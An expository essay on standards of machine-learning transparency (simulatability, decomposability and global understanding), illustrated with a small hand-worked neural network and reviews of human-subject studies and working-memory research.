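# Simulatability and Decomposability as Standards for a Transparent Model

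## Three ways of understanding a model

In machine learning, people call a model transparent when they can understand how it works, and opaque, or a black box, when they cannot. The distinction matters because courts, lenders and hospitals act on what models predict. There are three standards for understanding a model. Simulatability means that someone can take a single case and work out the model's answer with pencil and paper. Decomposability means that someone can know what each number inside the model stands for. Global understanding means knowing what the model would do with any case, including cases nobody has tried yet. A model that meets one of these standards can fail the others.

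### The models

A model is a rule that turns an input into an output. The input may be facts about a person, such as age, or the pixels of a photograph. Usually a computer learns the rule from data. During training, it adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of known examples.

A rule list is among the easiest models to read. It consists of if-then statements that a reader checks in order until one applies. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three rules, which predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts "no" for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, rule lists like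 this are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in the United States.

A decision tree arranges questions in branches. The reader starts at the root, and each answer leads to another question until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. Any rule list is also a decision tree, and a tree can be rewritten as a rule list.

A linear model multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight and adds up the results. An additive model also adds up results, but it replaces each weight with a function, usually of one input and occasionally of a few together. A reader can draw a function of one input as a curve. The curve for age, for example, might rise until 25 and then fall.

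Neural networks also multiply and add, but in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear step (commonly, replacing negative results with zero) and passes the result on. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that one prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for a human to follow.

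### Lipton's scheme

The usual vocabulary for transparency comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton objected that researchers often called some models, especially linear ones, interpretable without saying what they meant. The paper distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person understands: the entire model (simulatability), its individual parts (decomposability), or the procedure that trained it (algorithmic transparency).

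Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns how a model is trained. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), applies the term to a user's understanding of how the model gets from input to output. Lipton's version gives some confidence about what training will produce, but it doesn't show what the trained model does, so the rest of the discussion can leave it aside.

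Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an understandable meaning of its own. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A doctor can understand that node without looking at the rest of the tree. A model built on anonymised or heavily processed features fails this requirement even when the arithmetic is trivial.

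Simulatability is less tidy, because Lipton's account of it combines two demands. A person must be able to "contemplate the entire model at once", and must also be able to take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton treats the second demand as if it explained what the first means. That may be true for a very small model, but it is clearly false for a large decision tree, where a reader can follow one path to a leaf without looking at most of the tree's questions.

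Simulatability combines contemplating a whole model with stepping through it, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel treats as meaningfully different forms of transparency in a footnote to *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Other classifications separate the two without comment. *Methods Overview* distinguishes models that are interpretable in their entirety, as perhaps only the very simplest are, from models whose individual predictions a person can interpret. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise separate models whose full calculations people can understand from those where only the predictions make sense. Working scientists tend to keep only the requirement that a person can step through the model. For example, *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires that a biologist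 be able to compute the prediction for a single example by following the model step by step.

A good reason to prefer that narrower sense is that an observer can test it, whereas it is much harder to establish whether a person has contemplated an entire model. The observer can give someone the model and an input, then check whether they produce the right output in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

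Simulatability also has a newer meaning that is easy to confuse with Lipton's. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term for how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given explanations of them. The person may be asked to predict the output for a new input, or how the output would change if the input changed in a specified way. This test measures the explanations, and the person taking it need not run the model at all.

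Global understanding is knowing what a model does across all the inputs it may receive, including ones nobody has tried. Lipton's scheme does not treat it as a separate category. Stepping through one input reveals only one output, and even someone who has read every parameter may know the rule without knowing what follows from it, just as a student can learn all the axioms of geometry and hardly any of the theorems.

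A reader can have a global understanding of a model without picturing it. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* correctly argues that nobody can really imagine a linear model with five features, because nobody can picture the surface it defines in that many dimensions. But the reader can still understand the model through its weights. If the weight on one input is 2, raising that input by one adds 2 to the output, whatever the other inputs are. The reader can answer a whole family of what-if questions from that one number.

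### Whether a simulatable model is also decomposable

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat each level of transparency as including the ones before it, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They support this with the example of a growing decision tree. A small tree is simulatable. With enough added branches, a person can no longer evaluate the whole tree but can still understand each question, so the tree is now only decomposable. With even more branches and complicated relations among the features, a person needs mathematical analysis to understand the tree. They make much the same argument about rule sets and additive models.

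For those model families, it is convincing that simulatable models are also decomposable. A tree built on familiar features has readable questions from the start, and as it grows, a reader can still read its parts after it has become too large to simulate. But the small tree is decomposable because its questions are readable, regardless of its size. Testing whether simulatability implies decomposability therefore requires a small model with unreadable parts.

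A neural network will serve, with weights invented for the purpose. It has two inputs, a person's age in decades and the number of prior offences, and two hidden units:

- first unit: 1.2 × age + 0.5 × priors − 3, or zero if that is negative
- second unit: 0.9 × age + 0.8 × priors − 2, or zero if that is negative
- score: 1.5 × second unit − 2 × first unit − 0.5, where a positive score means "yes, will reoffend"

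For a 20-year-old with three priors, the first unit comes to 2.4 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.9 and the second to 1.8 + 2.4 − 2 = 2.2. The score is 3.3 − 1.8 − 0.5 = 1, so the answer is yes. For a 40-year-old with one prior, the units come to 2.3 and 2.4, the score is −1.5, and the answer is no. Every case takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and three comparisons with zero, which anyone can do with a pencil in a couple of minutes.

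It is hard to say what the first unit stands for. It rises with both age and priors, but the name "index of age and record" would fit the second unit equally well, and the two units move the score in opposite directions. A probation officer reading the weights would recognise only the inputs. The network is therefore simulatable, in the sense that a person can step through the calculation, but it is not decomposable.

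Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would not accept the example as it stands. They count a network with a single unit as simulatable, but their summary table lists multi-layer networks as failing at every level, regardless of size. Lipton, by contrast, remarks that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also require that a person be able to think and reason about a simulatable model as a whole. If reasoning about the whole includes knowing what the parts mean, then simulatable models are decomposable by definition, but working out the right answer by hand no longer shows that a model is simulatable. The claim that every simulatable model is decomposable can therefore be defended if simulating a model means contemplating it as a whole, but the small network is a counterexample if it means stepping through the calculation. Lipton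 introduces simulatability and decomposability as separate notions and doesn't claim that either implies the other, which is safer.

The opposite direction is undisputed. A model can have readable parts and still be too big for a person to run or survey. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges* that analysing a model's components requires parts that make sense individually, but that the user need not understand the whole model.

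The same network also separates running a model from knowing its behaviour. The two worked cases suggest that the score falls with age. For people with one prior offence, that is wrong over part of the range. The network gives such a person a "no" at 17, a "yes" from 18 to 25, and a "no" again from 26. The reversal happens because below about 21 the first unit sits at zero, and only the second, which pushes the score up with age, has any effect. A reader can discover this by working through which units are at zero and which are not. For inputs that are never negative there are just three combinations, and in each the score reduces to a simple formula:

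- both units at zero: −0.5
- only the second unit above zero: 1.35 × age + 1.2 × priors − 3.5
- both above zero: 2.5 − 1.05 × age + 0.2 × priors

Those three lines give a global understanding of the network. Deriving them took algebra that isn't needed to follow a single run, and each added hidden unit can double the number of combinations to check.

### Transparent to whom

Creel writes about scientific computing in general, including climate models and particle physics, and divides transparency differently, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. Creel argues that each can occur without the others.

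This division gives Creel an objection to Lipton's demand that a person be able to step through a model. Following a single input through to its output reveals only one path, which may be unrepresentative. If a person could trace only the failure case that immediately produces an error message, would the model count as transparent? Creel allows that Lipton's wording is ambiguous and that he might have meant a person should be able to trace every path. But there are infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody could cover every path one run at a time. A person needs to know how the parts relate to one another, and Creel thinks structural transparency captures the best features of both simulatability and decomposability.

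Creel's remarks on neural networks apply directly to the nine-parameter example. Someone who has the weights and input of a smaller network can trace how every unit responds and so predict the classification, but may still have no idea why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. Creel attributes this to a lack of functional transparency, the closest of the three forms to global understanding. The two still differ, because a person can know exactly which algorithm a program carries out without being able to say what it will output. Creel notes that for some computations, the only way to find out is to complete them.

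Run transparency has no counterpart among the three standards. Working through a model by hand shows what the model should compute, but the machine may have done something else. Creel mentions telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data. A hand calculation from the intended data would give the right result and would not show the fault.

All of these definitions leave the reader implicit, but Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity relative to a particular knower at a particular time. A process is opaque to a knower who does not, at that time, know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing or justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the knower's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys illustrates relevance with a mathematical proof, in which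 one person regards a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to state.

Greif explains this relativity in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Individuals differ in what they already know and in what they want from a model, and there is often no common benchmark for which elements are relevant. People also share limits on the amount and complexity of information they can process, and those limits make some processes opaque to everyone. The little network illustrates the individual differences. A reader who knows only arithmetic can run it but will find the rest opaque. A week into an algebra course, the same reader may be able to derive the three formulas, even though the network hasn't changed.

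A claim that a model is transparent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a reader and a purpose. A defendant contesting one prediction may need only the calculation for that case, while an official deciding whether to adopt the model needs to know how it would treat future defendants. Creel stipulates the reader, considering only opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable users. For simulatability, the more important constraint is one that all human readers share, a small working memory, which holds information while a person uses it.

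### The scheme in current use

Researchers still sort models by Lipton's categories. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets and gave each method one primary label. They labelled linear and additive models "decomposable", and decision trees "simulatable", along with the short formulas that symbolic regression finds by searching through mathematical expressions. Methods such as k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones, are "algorithmically transparent", in the later sense of an open path from input to output. Their definition of simulatability still combines the two demands that a person should be able to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output for a given input.

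The benchmark does not test simulatability or decomposability on people. Billa and colleagues ensure simulatability by limiting model structure, for example by capping standard decision trees at a depth of six, and they say they did not try to measure interpretability. That is reasonable in a study of predictive performance, but the labels describe families of models and can mislead about a particular member. A linear model with three weights is labelled "decomposable", even though it is easier to run by hand than many of the depth-six trees labelled "simulatable".

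Judging individual models against each standard avoids the problem. The table does this for the three-rule list, the nine-parameter network and an additive model with 40 terms, where each term is a curve for one familiar input. The reader is an adult with pencil and paper and no special training.

The rule list meets every standard. All three of its rules give the same answer, so their order makes no difference, and a reader can quickly spot oddities, such as a man with no priors getting a "yes" at 20 and a "no" at 21. The additive model is the hardest to classify. A person can run it by reading 40 values off 40 curves and adding them up, but this is slow and easy to get wrong. However, each curve shows what its input contributes to the total, regardless of the values of the other 39.

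| Model | Simulatability: can the reader work out one output? | Decomposability: does each part have a meaning of its own? | Global understanding: does the reader know what it does across all inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list | Yes, with at most three checks | Yes, every condition is in plain words | Yes, three short descriptions cover everyone who gets a "yes" |
| Additive model with 40 one-input terms | Doubtful: 40 readings and a long sum | Yes, one curve for each familiar input | In part: the reader can say how changing one input moves the total, but not easily which combinations of 40 inputs carry it past a given threshold |
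| Neural network with nine parameters | Yes, in a couple of minutes | No, the hidden units correspond to nothing the reader can name | Not from running it; a reader with some algebra can reduce it to three formulas |

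## Running a model in one's head

Running a decision tree by hand takes little memory, because the person can forget each question once it is answered. A linear model takes more, since the person has to keep a running total and compare it at the end with a threshold, often zero. A neural network requires one such sum for each hidden unit, and the person has to write the results down because every unit in the next layer uses them.

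In practice, people take shortcuts. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The students had either a small decision tree or a set of linear weights that approximated the network. With the tree, they followed the branches from the top. With the weights, some multiplied and added, but dropped the small terms and rounded the rest. Others skipped the arithmetic. They noted the sign of each weight, looked at whether each value was high or low for that feature, and judged which class the total would indicate.

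For a yes-or-no prediction, rough arithmetic is often good enough, because only the sign of the total matters. It fails when the total is close to zero, and one student complained about this.

Rawshan and colleagues then ran a larger online experiment with 340 people who had passed a comprehension check that another 300 failed. The trees were two or three levels deep. With a tree on the screen, people predicted the network's decision correctly in 75% of the wine trials and 79% of the mushroom trials. The researchers had chosen cases so that the tree and the network agreed 90% of the time, so following the tree correctly in every trial would have scored 90%. People fell more than ten points short of that, although the task takes at most three comparisons. With linear weights instead of a tree, they scored 66% on the mushroom trials, probably in part because a simple sum fits that dataset less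 well.

### Total size and the work of one prediction

Lipton noticed that the simulatability of a decision tree could refer to either the size of the whole tree or the length of the path from root to leaf, and that the size can grow much faster than the path. A full tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 questions, but a single prediction uses only 10 of them. An eleventh level would roughly double the size of the tree but add only one question to each prediction.

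The gap is much smaller for other models. A linear model with 40 weights uses all 40 for every prediction, and a neural network also uses all its weights, although multiplying by zero is quick. A rule list takes one check for a case that matches the first rule, and as many checks as there are rules for a case that matches none.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, separately measured the effects of how many leaves a tree has and how deep a person must go into it to answer a question. They tested 69 students, researchers and university staff in Slovenia and Croatia on trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes, such as birds and fish. When the task was to classify one animal, going a level deeper significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the rated difficulty in 16 of 18. Extra leaves also slowed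 people down, but less consistently. Neither made people less accurate, because the task was so easy that they got 97.6% of the answers right.

Another task was to find a property that is rare within a class, for example that a few birds cannot fly. People had to look through most of the tree, and the number of leaves mattered more for this task. They got only 73% right, with data-mining experts at 89% and students at 64%. Piltaver and colleagues also asked people how comprehensible each tree was as a whole. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree.

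So the main difficulty in using a tree on one case is its depth, and the main difficulty in saying something about the whole tree is its size. The evidence comes from small trees, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending it to large ones. But the gap between the two difficulties can only widen as trees grow. Even a tree capped at six levels, as standard trees were in Billa and colleagues' benchmark, can contain 63 questions, while a prediction requires answering at most six.

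### Counting operations

Path length can't be used to compare a tree with a linear model or a network, because those have no paths. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring all three by the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. They rewrote the prediction code of a popular machine-learning library in plain Python and counted each arithmetic and logical step as the program ran.

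They illustrate the count with a single tree and two inputs. The input a = −80, b = 200 reaches a leaf at depth 5 and takes 17 operations. The input a = −64, b = 115 reaches a leaf at depth 10 and takes 32. Each question on the path takes three operations: the program fetches the question from memory, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison. The leaf takes two, a fetch and a check. A path of depth d therefore takes 3d + 2 operations. The full tree with 1,023 questions would also take 32, because the count depends only on the path's length.

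The total number of operations is a crude measure of human effort because it counts every step as one operation, however hard the step is. Noticing that a branch has ended takes a person almost no effort, whereas multiplying −220 by −0.09, as one of the study's worksheets requires, takes some work. Slack and colleagues also tallied arithmetic and logical operations separately, but their main comparisons use the total.

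### A thousand people with worksheets

To see whether people can run these models, Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants online, all with at least a high-school education. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression is a linear model with an extra step that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The answer is "yes" if that number is at least 0.5. The researchers invented the data and named the inputs a, b, c and so on, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

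People saw the decision tree as an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply, where to write each result and what to add up. They could type the last formula into a search engine. For the neural network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. Slack and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet printed in the paper has two such layers.

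People then answered a what-if question, in which one input changed slightly and they had to give the model's new answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Slack and colleagues justify the two tasks with the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct and to argue about how much it would change if a fact about the client were slightly different.

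Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the small change altered the answer half the time. Guessing or repeating the model's original answer would therefore score 50% on average. The analysis covers the 930 people who said they had really tried and who got a simple addition right.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the what-if question | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
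| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better than guessing on every task with every model, except on the what-if question about the network. The p-value for that question is 0.78 after correcting for the 28 statistical tests that the researchers considered, and would be about 0.03 without the correction. People may have understood something about the network, but their understanding must have been slight.

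The percentages also overstate people's ability, because someone who guesses is right half of the time. If everyone either worked out the answer correctly or guessed, then about 54% of people could run the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network, and only 7% could answer the what-if question about the network. Slack and colleagues call all three models simulatable because people beat chance, which is a generous standard if only one person in five can run the network.

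These results should also lower expectations for the nine-parameter network introduced earlier. Someone comfortable with arithmetic can work through that network with a pencil in a couple of minutes. The printed worksheet has 25 parameters, so it takes longer, but some participants spent more than half an hour on a network.

### Why correct calculation is not understanding

A person can complete the worksheet without knowing what the network does, because every step is written out. The what-if question doesn't provide those steps. In the example printed in the paper, a falls from −85 to −89 while b stays at −17. The completed calculation shows all three units in the second layer at zero, and the answer is "no". Lowering a raises two values in the first layer, but these enter the second layer only with negative or zero weights, so the three units stay at zero and the answer is still "no".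 Seeing this makes almost all the arithmetic unnecessary, but someone who has only followed the instructions has to repeat the whole calculation without blanks to fill in.

Of the 556 people who gave the right answer for the network on the original input, 337 (61%) also answered the what-if question correctly. For trees, the proportion was 83%. Some of the 556 had only guessed, so the figure for people who did the calculation may be higher.

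The tree's good result on what-if questions is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because a person can answer such a question by following the tree again from the top, about as quickly as the first time. What-if questions test whether someone understands a model only if running it again takes too much effort.

Finding a change that would reverse the model's answer is harder, because it can't be done with a single run. Rawshan and colleagues asked people to find such a change by altering one property of a wine or mushroom. For wine, people succeeded 44% of the time with linear weights and 27% of the time with trees. With linear weights, a person can calculate the change needed in a property by dividing the gap between the total and zero by that property's weight. With trees, people often moved a value across the threshold in the first or last question on the path, or repeated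 a change they had made before.

The poor result on the network may have other causes. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people never understood the task. People also spent much less time on the what-if questions than on the original ones. The researchers think this shows people were reasoning about the change rather than running the model again, but they could equally have been tired of arithmetic, which might explain part of the drop from 556 to 499. Either way, someone who knows only how to multiply and add can get a right answer by following the worksheet.

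The operation count had mixed success in predicting how well people performed. People took longer as the number of operations rose, both on the original inputs and on the what-if questions. Accuracy clearly fell with the count for trees, but showed no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the networks. The counts for those two kinds of model didn't overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of a different model. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. Slack and colleagues did not test any other model of that size, so the cause could be the length of the calculation or the network itself.

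They list further limits. The data were artificial, the results depend on these particular worksheets, and a survey error lost the answers for two inputs to one of the trees. They treat the tasks as a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable. Passing would not show that people understand the model in any fuller sense.

### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

People might want to be able to predict a model because this should help them decide when to rely on it and when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

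In a two-by-two design, the model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and people saw either its coefficients (another name for the weights) or a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the presentation. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

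The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, the people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, even compared with people who saw none.

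A pilot for a later experiment suggests that some people did learn to run the smaller model in their heads. After they had seen a few apartments with the model's coefficients shown, their first estimates for new apartments moved closer to the model's predictions, even though they made those estimates before seeing the predictions.

Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients strayed from its predictions about as much as people who saw the eight-feature black box. Straying less would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's predictions were better on average than their adjusted ones.

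The last two apartments were odd. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The second and third bathrooms add $700,000 to the model's prediction, which is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. Anyone who could see the coefficients could have worked this out, but people who saw them corrected the prediction less than people who were shown a black-box model. The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. The other odd apartment was real and less extreme, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

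Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, where people who are busy reading coefficients may fail to notice that the apartment is strange. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People gave their own estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, so those who could predict the model well had a high number in front of them. Those with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses of its prediction were too low, which helped their own estimates.

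The third experiment, with 1,000 people, fits this account. Visible coefficients no longer did any harm when people estimated the price of every apartment before hearing about any model, and later revised their estimates with the original ones on the screen.

The fourth experiment tested overload more directly. Its 800 participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of them saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction, as before. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a small difference remained but was not statistically significant.

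Once the warning drew people's attention to the apartment, the coefficients did little or no harm. This makes overload the most likely explanation, though the experiment did not directly measure what people were looking at. The warning might also have worked by making everyone suspicious of the model.

The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients. They saw the large value for each bathroom and designed the odd apartments to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The same two numbers that helped them look for inputs on which the model would fail hindered participants, who were using the model to price one apartment after another. All four experiments tested laypeople on one kind of model and one kind of decision, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently.

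Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found another task on which shorter explanations did not help. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features, numbering from 1 to 19. The number of features had no detectable effect on how well people chose. People who saw random bars chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 51% to 62% for the three genuine kinds of explanation. Dinu and colleagues therefore question whether simulatability is a good proxy for interpretability in general. They didn't ask anyone to simulate a model, so their results bear only indirectly on simulation, but they suggest that making a model easier to predict need not make it easier to judge.

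Researchers still often measure understanding with prediction tests. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses one as its main measure and treats prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding.

### Operating a model on blank paper

In all the worksheet tasks, people could look at the model while they worked. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a standard called theory simulatability, under which a person studies the algorithm for a few hours, hands back all the material, and then has to run the algorithm with a pen and a blank sheet of paper. The post distinguishes this from decision simulatability, where a person can step through the algorithm and arrive at the same output.

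The main example is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program chooses a move by trying out many possible continuations of the game and favouring the moves that turn out well. A person who could simulate a strong program of this kind in a reasonable time could play as well as the program. Nobody can, so the method fails Lipton's test. But a programmer can learn how it works in an hour and, given enough time, could carry it out on paper. Someone who spent hours studying the weights of a large neural network would still be unable to write down how it works.

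Commenters objected that this has little to do with simulation. With unlimited paper and time, a person can work through any computer program by hand, including a neural network. Tree search differs because its instructions are short enough to remember, so the real distinction is compressibility, or how briefly someone can describe the algorithm. A large decision tree also fails the blank-paper test, since nobody could remember all its questions. The post's author agreed about large trees and accepted that the two ideas are similar.

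The objection is largely right. The nine-parameter network passes the blank-paper test because a person can memorise nine numbers without learning what the hidden units stand for. The post's author acknowledges that someone could memorise the weights of a very small network. Passing the test also does not guarantee global understanding, since someone who can carry out tree search on paper may still have to finish the calculation to learn which move it will choose.

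The test does add one thing to compressibility, which is that the person has to find the short description. The usual measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A network might have a very short description that nobody is able to discover. In the discussion under *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a commenter suggested a different measure, Kt complexity, which also takes time into account. It is the smallest value of

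len(p) + log(t)

over all programs p that produce the result, where len(p) is the length of the program in bits and t is the time it takes to run. With logarithms to base 2, a program that runs a million times longer scores only about 20 bits worse, so a short but slow method like tree search still does well. The formula also reflects how hard the program is to find. A systematic search that gives shorter programs a larger share of the time needs roughly 2^len(p) × t steps to come across p, and the logarithm of that number is len(p) + log(t). People don't search like this, so the formula is at best a rough guide to what someone could discover in a few hours.

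One way to get a short description of a network is to train the network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. The post describes a method by Mike Wu and colleagues that penalises a network during training if the tree that imitates it needs many questions for an average input. The resulting trees agree with their networks on about 85–90% of test cases. A commenter asked what a reader should make of the remaining cases, where a person who follows the tree perfectly still reaches a different answer from the network.

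Rawshan and colleagues' experiment included a small version of the blank-paper test. In some trials, they hid the tree or the weights that people had been using. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 79% to 64% for mushrooms and from 75% to 64% for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. A person who has forgotten the exact weights may still remember that alcohol counts in favour and vinegar taint against, which is often enough for a rough judgement. A tree is harder to use from memory because the person needs the right property, threshold and next question at every step. One student in the earlier interviews remembered a threshold as 0.56 when the one that applied was 0.72.

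## What working memory can hold, and what that means for models

Hiding a decision tree makes people worse at using it because they then have to rely on working memory. Psychologists usually put the capacity of working memory at either seven items or four. These numbers come from different experiments, and neither measures how many rules or weights a person can follow on a page.

### Where seven comes from

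Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, described two kinds of experiment that both gave results near seven. In one kind, people identify a single stimulus. For example, listeners heard tones of different pitches and identified each by its assigned number. They never made mistakes with two or three different tones and rarely did with four, but they often did with five or more.

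Miller measured in bits how well people could tell stimuli such as tones apart. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and n bits are enough to decide among 2^n. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers conveyed no more than about 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish about six pitches (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). People could distinguish about five levels of loudness and four of saltiness. Across all the simple qualities for which Miller had data, the average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

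The other kind of experiment measures memory span, the longest list someone can repeat after hearing it once. People remember fewer items when each item carries more information, but the drop is much smaller than it would be if memory held a fixed number of bits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so a span of seven digits comes to about 23 bits. A fixed limit of 23 bits would allow 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three words picked at random from 1,000, at about 10 bits each. People remembered about nine binary digits and about five words.

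Miller concluded that the amount of information limits judgements of pitch or loudness, while the number of items limits memory span. The number seven appears in both limits, and Miller admitted to making the "fundamental mistake" of treating this as a sign of one underlying process. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Memory span is counted in chunks, groups that a person holds in memory as one unit. The psychologist Sidney Smith showed how much chunking can add. One code replaces each group of three binary digits with a digit from 0 to 7, so that 101 becomes 5 and 110 becomes 6. This reduces eighteen binary digits, twice what people can normally repeat, to six digits. Volunteers who studied codes like this for five or ten minutes could repeat more binary digits than before, but not as many as the recoding should have allowed.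 Miller thought they were losing part of the next group while still translating the last one. Smith practised much longer and reached about 40 binary digits.

Miller conceded that psychologists could not say exactly what makes something a chunk. The five words that people remembered could also be counted as about 15 speech sounds, and his only reason for counting words was intuition. Almost sixty years later, *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) still described measurement as an open problem.

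### Why later estimates are nearer four

People who repeat seven digits have usually rehearsed them silently or grouped them like a phone number. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, distinguished "pure" limits from "compound" ones, where it is unclear how many separate chunks a person is holding. The pure limits averaged about four chunks.

Some of the evidence comes from a test with coloured squares. A person briefly sees several squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and has to say whether a particular square has changed colour. Cowan estimated the number of squares held in memory as

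k = N × (H + C − 1)

where N is the number of squares shown, H is the proportion of changes that the person notices, and C is the proportion of unchanged squares that the person correctly calls unchanged. The formula subtracts 1 because H and C add up to 1 for someone who only guesses. Someone who sees eight squares, notices 70% of changes and is right about 75% of unchanged squares has k = 8 × 0.45 = 3.6. Young adults usually score between three and four, though a few studies have found averages above five.

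Chen and Cowan tested how silent rehearsal affects memory for words. They taught people some words in pairs, then tested them on lists of single words and lists of pairs. To block rehearsal, they had people repeat the word "the" throughout each trial. With rehearsal blocked, people remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or pairs, so they remembered roughly twice as many words from the lists of pairs.

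*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) describes earlier work in which Chen and Cowan let people rehearse and found that the apparent limit depended on the scoring. With strict scoring, which required each word to be in its correct position, people did about as well on four pairs as on eight single words, which suggests a limit on the number of words. With lenient scoring, they did about as well on six pairs as on six single words, which suggests a limit on the number of chunks, whether single words or pairs.

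Rehearsal speed may matter too. *Is the superior verbal memory span of Mandarin speakers due to faster rehearsal?* (2017) found that Mandarin speakers say digits faster than English speakers and can repeat longer lists. The advantage extended to common words, so it can't come only from greater practice with digits.

How many items people can hold in working memory also depends heavily on the material. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, cite average spans of 7.7 for digits, 5.5 for words and 3.4 for nonsense syllables. For pictures of shaded cubes, the span is between one and two. The span for a model's inputs and weights can fall anywhere in this range, depending on whether the reader knows the names.

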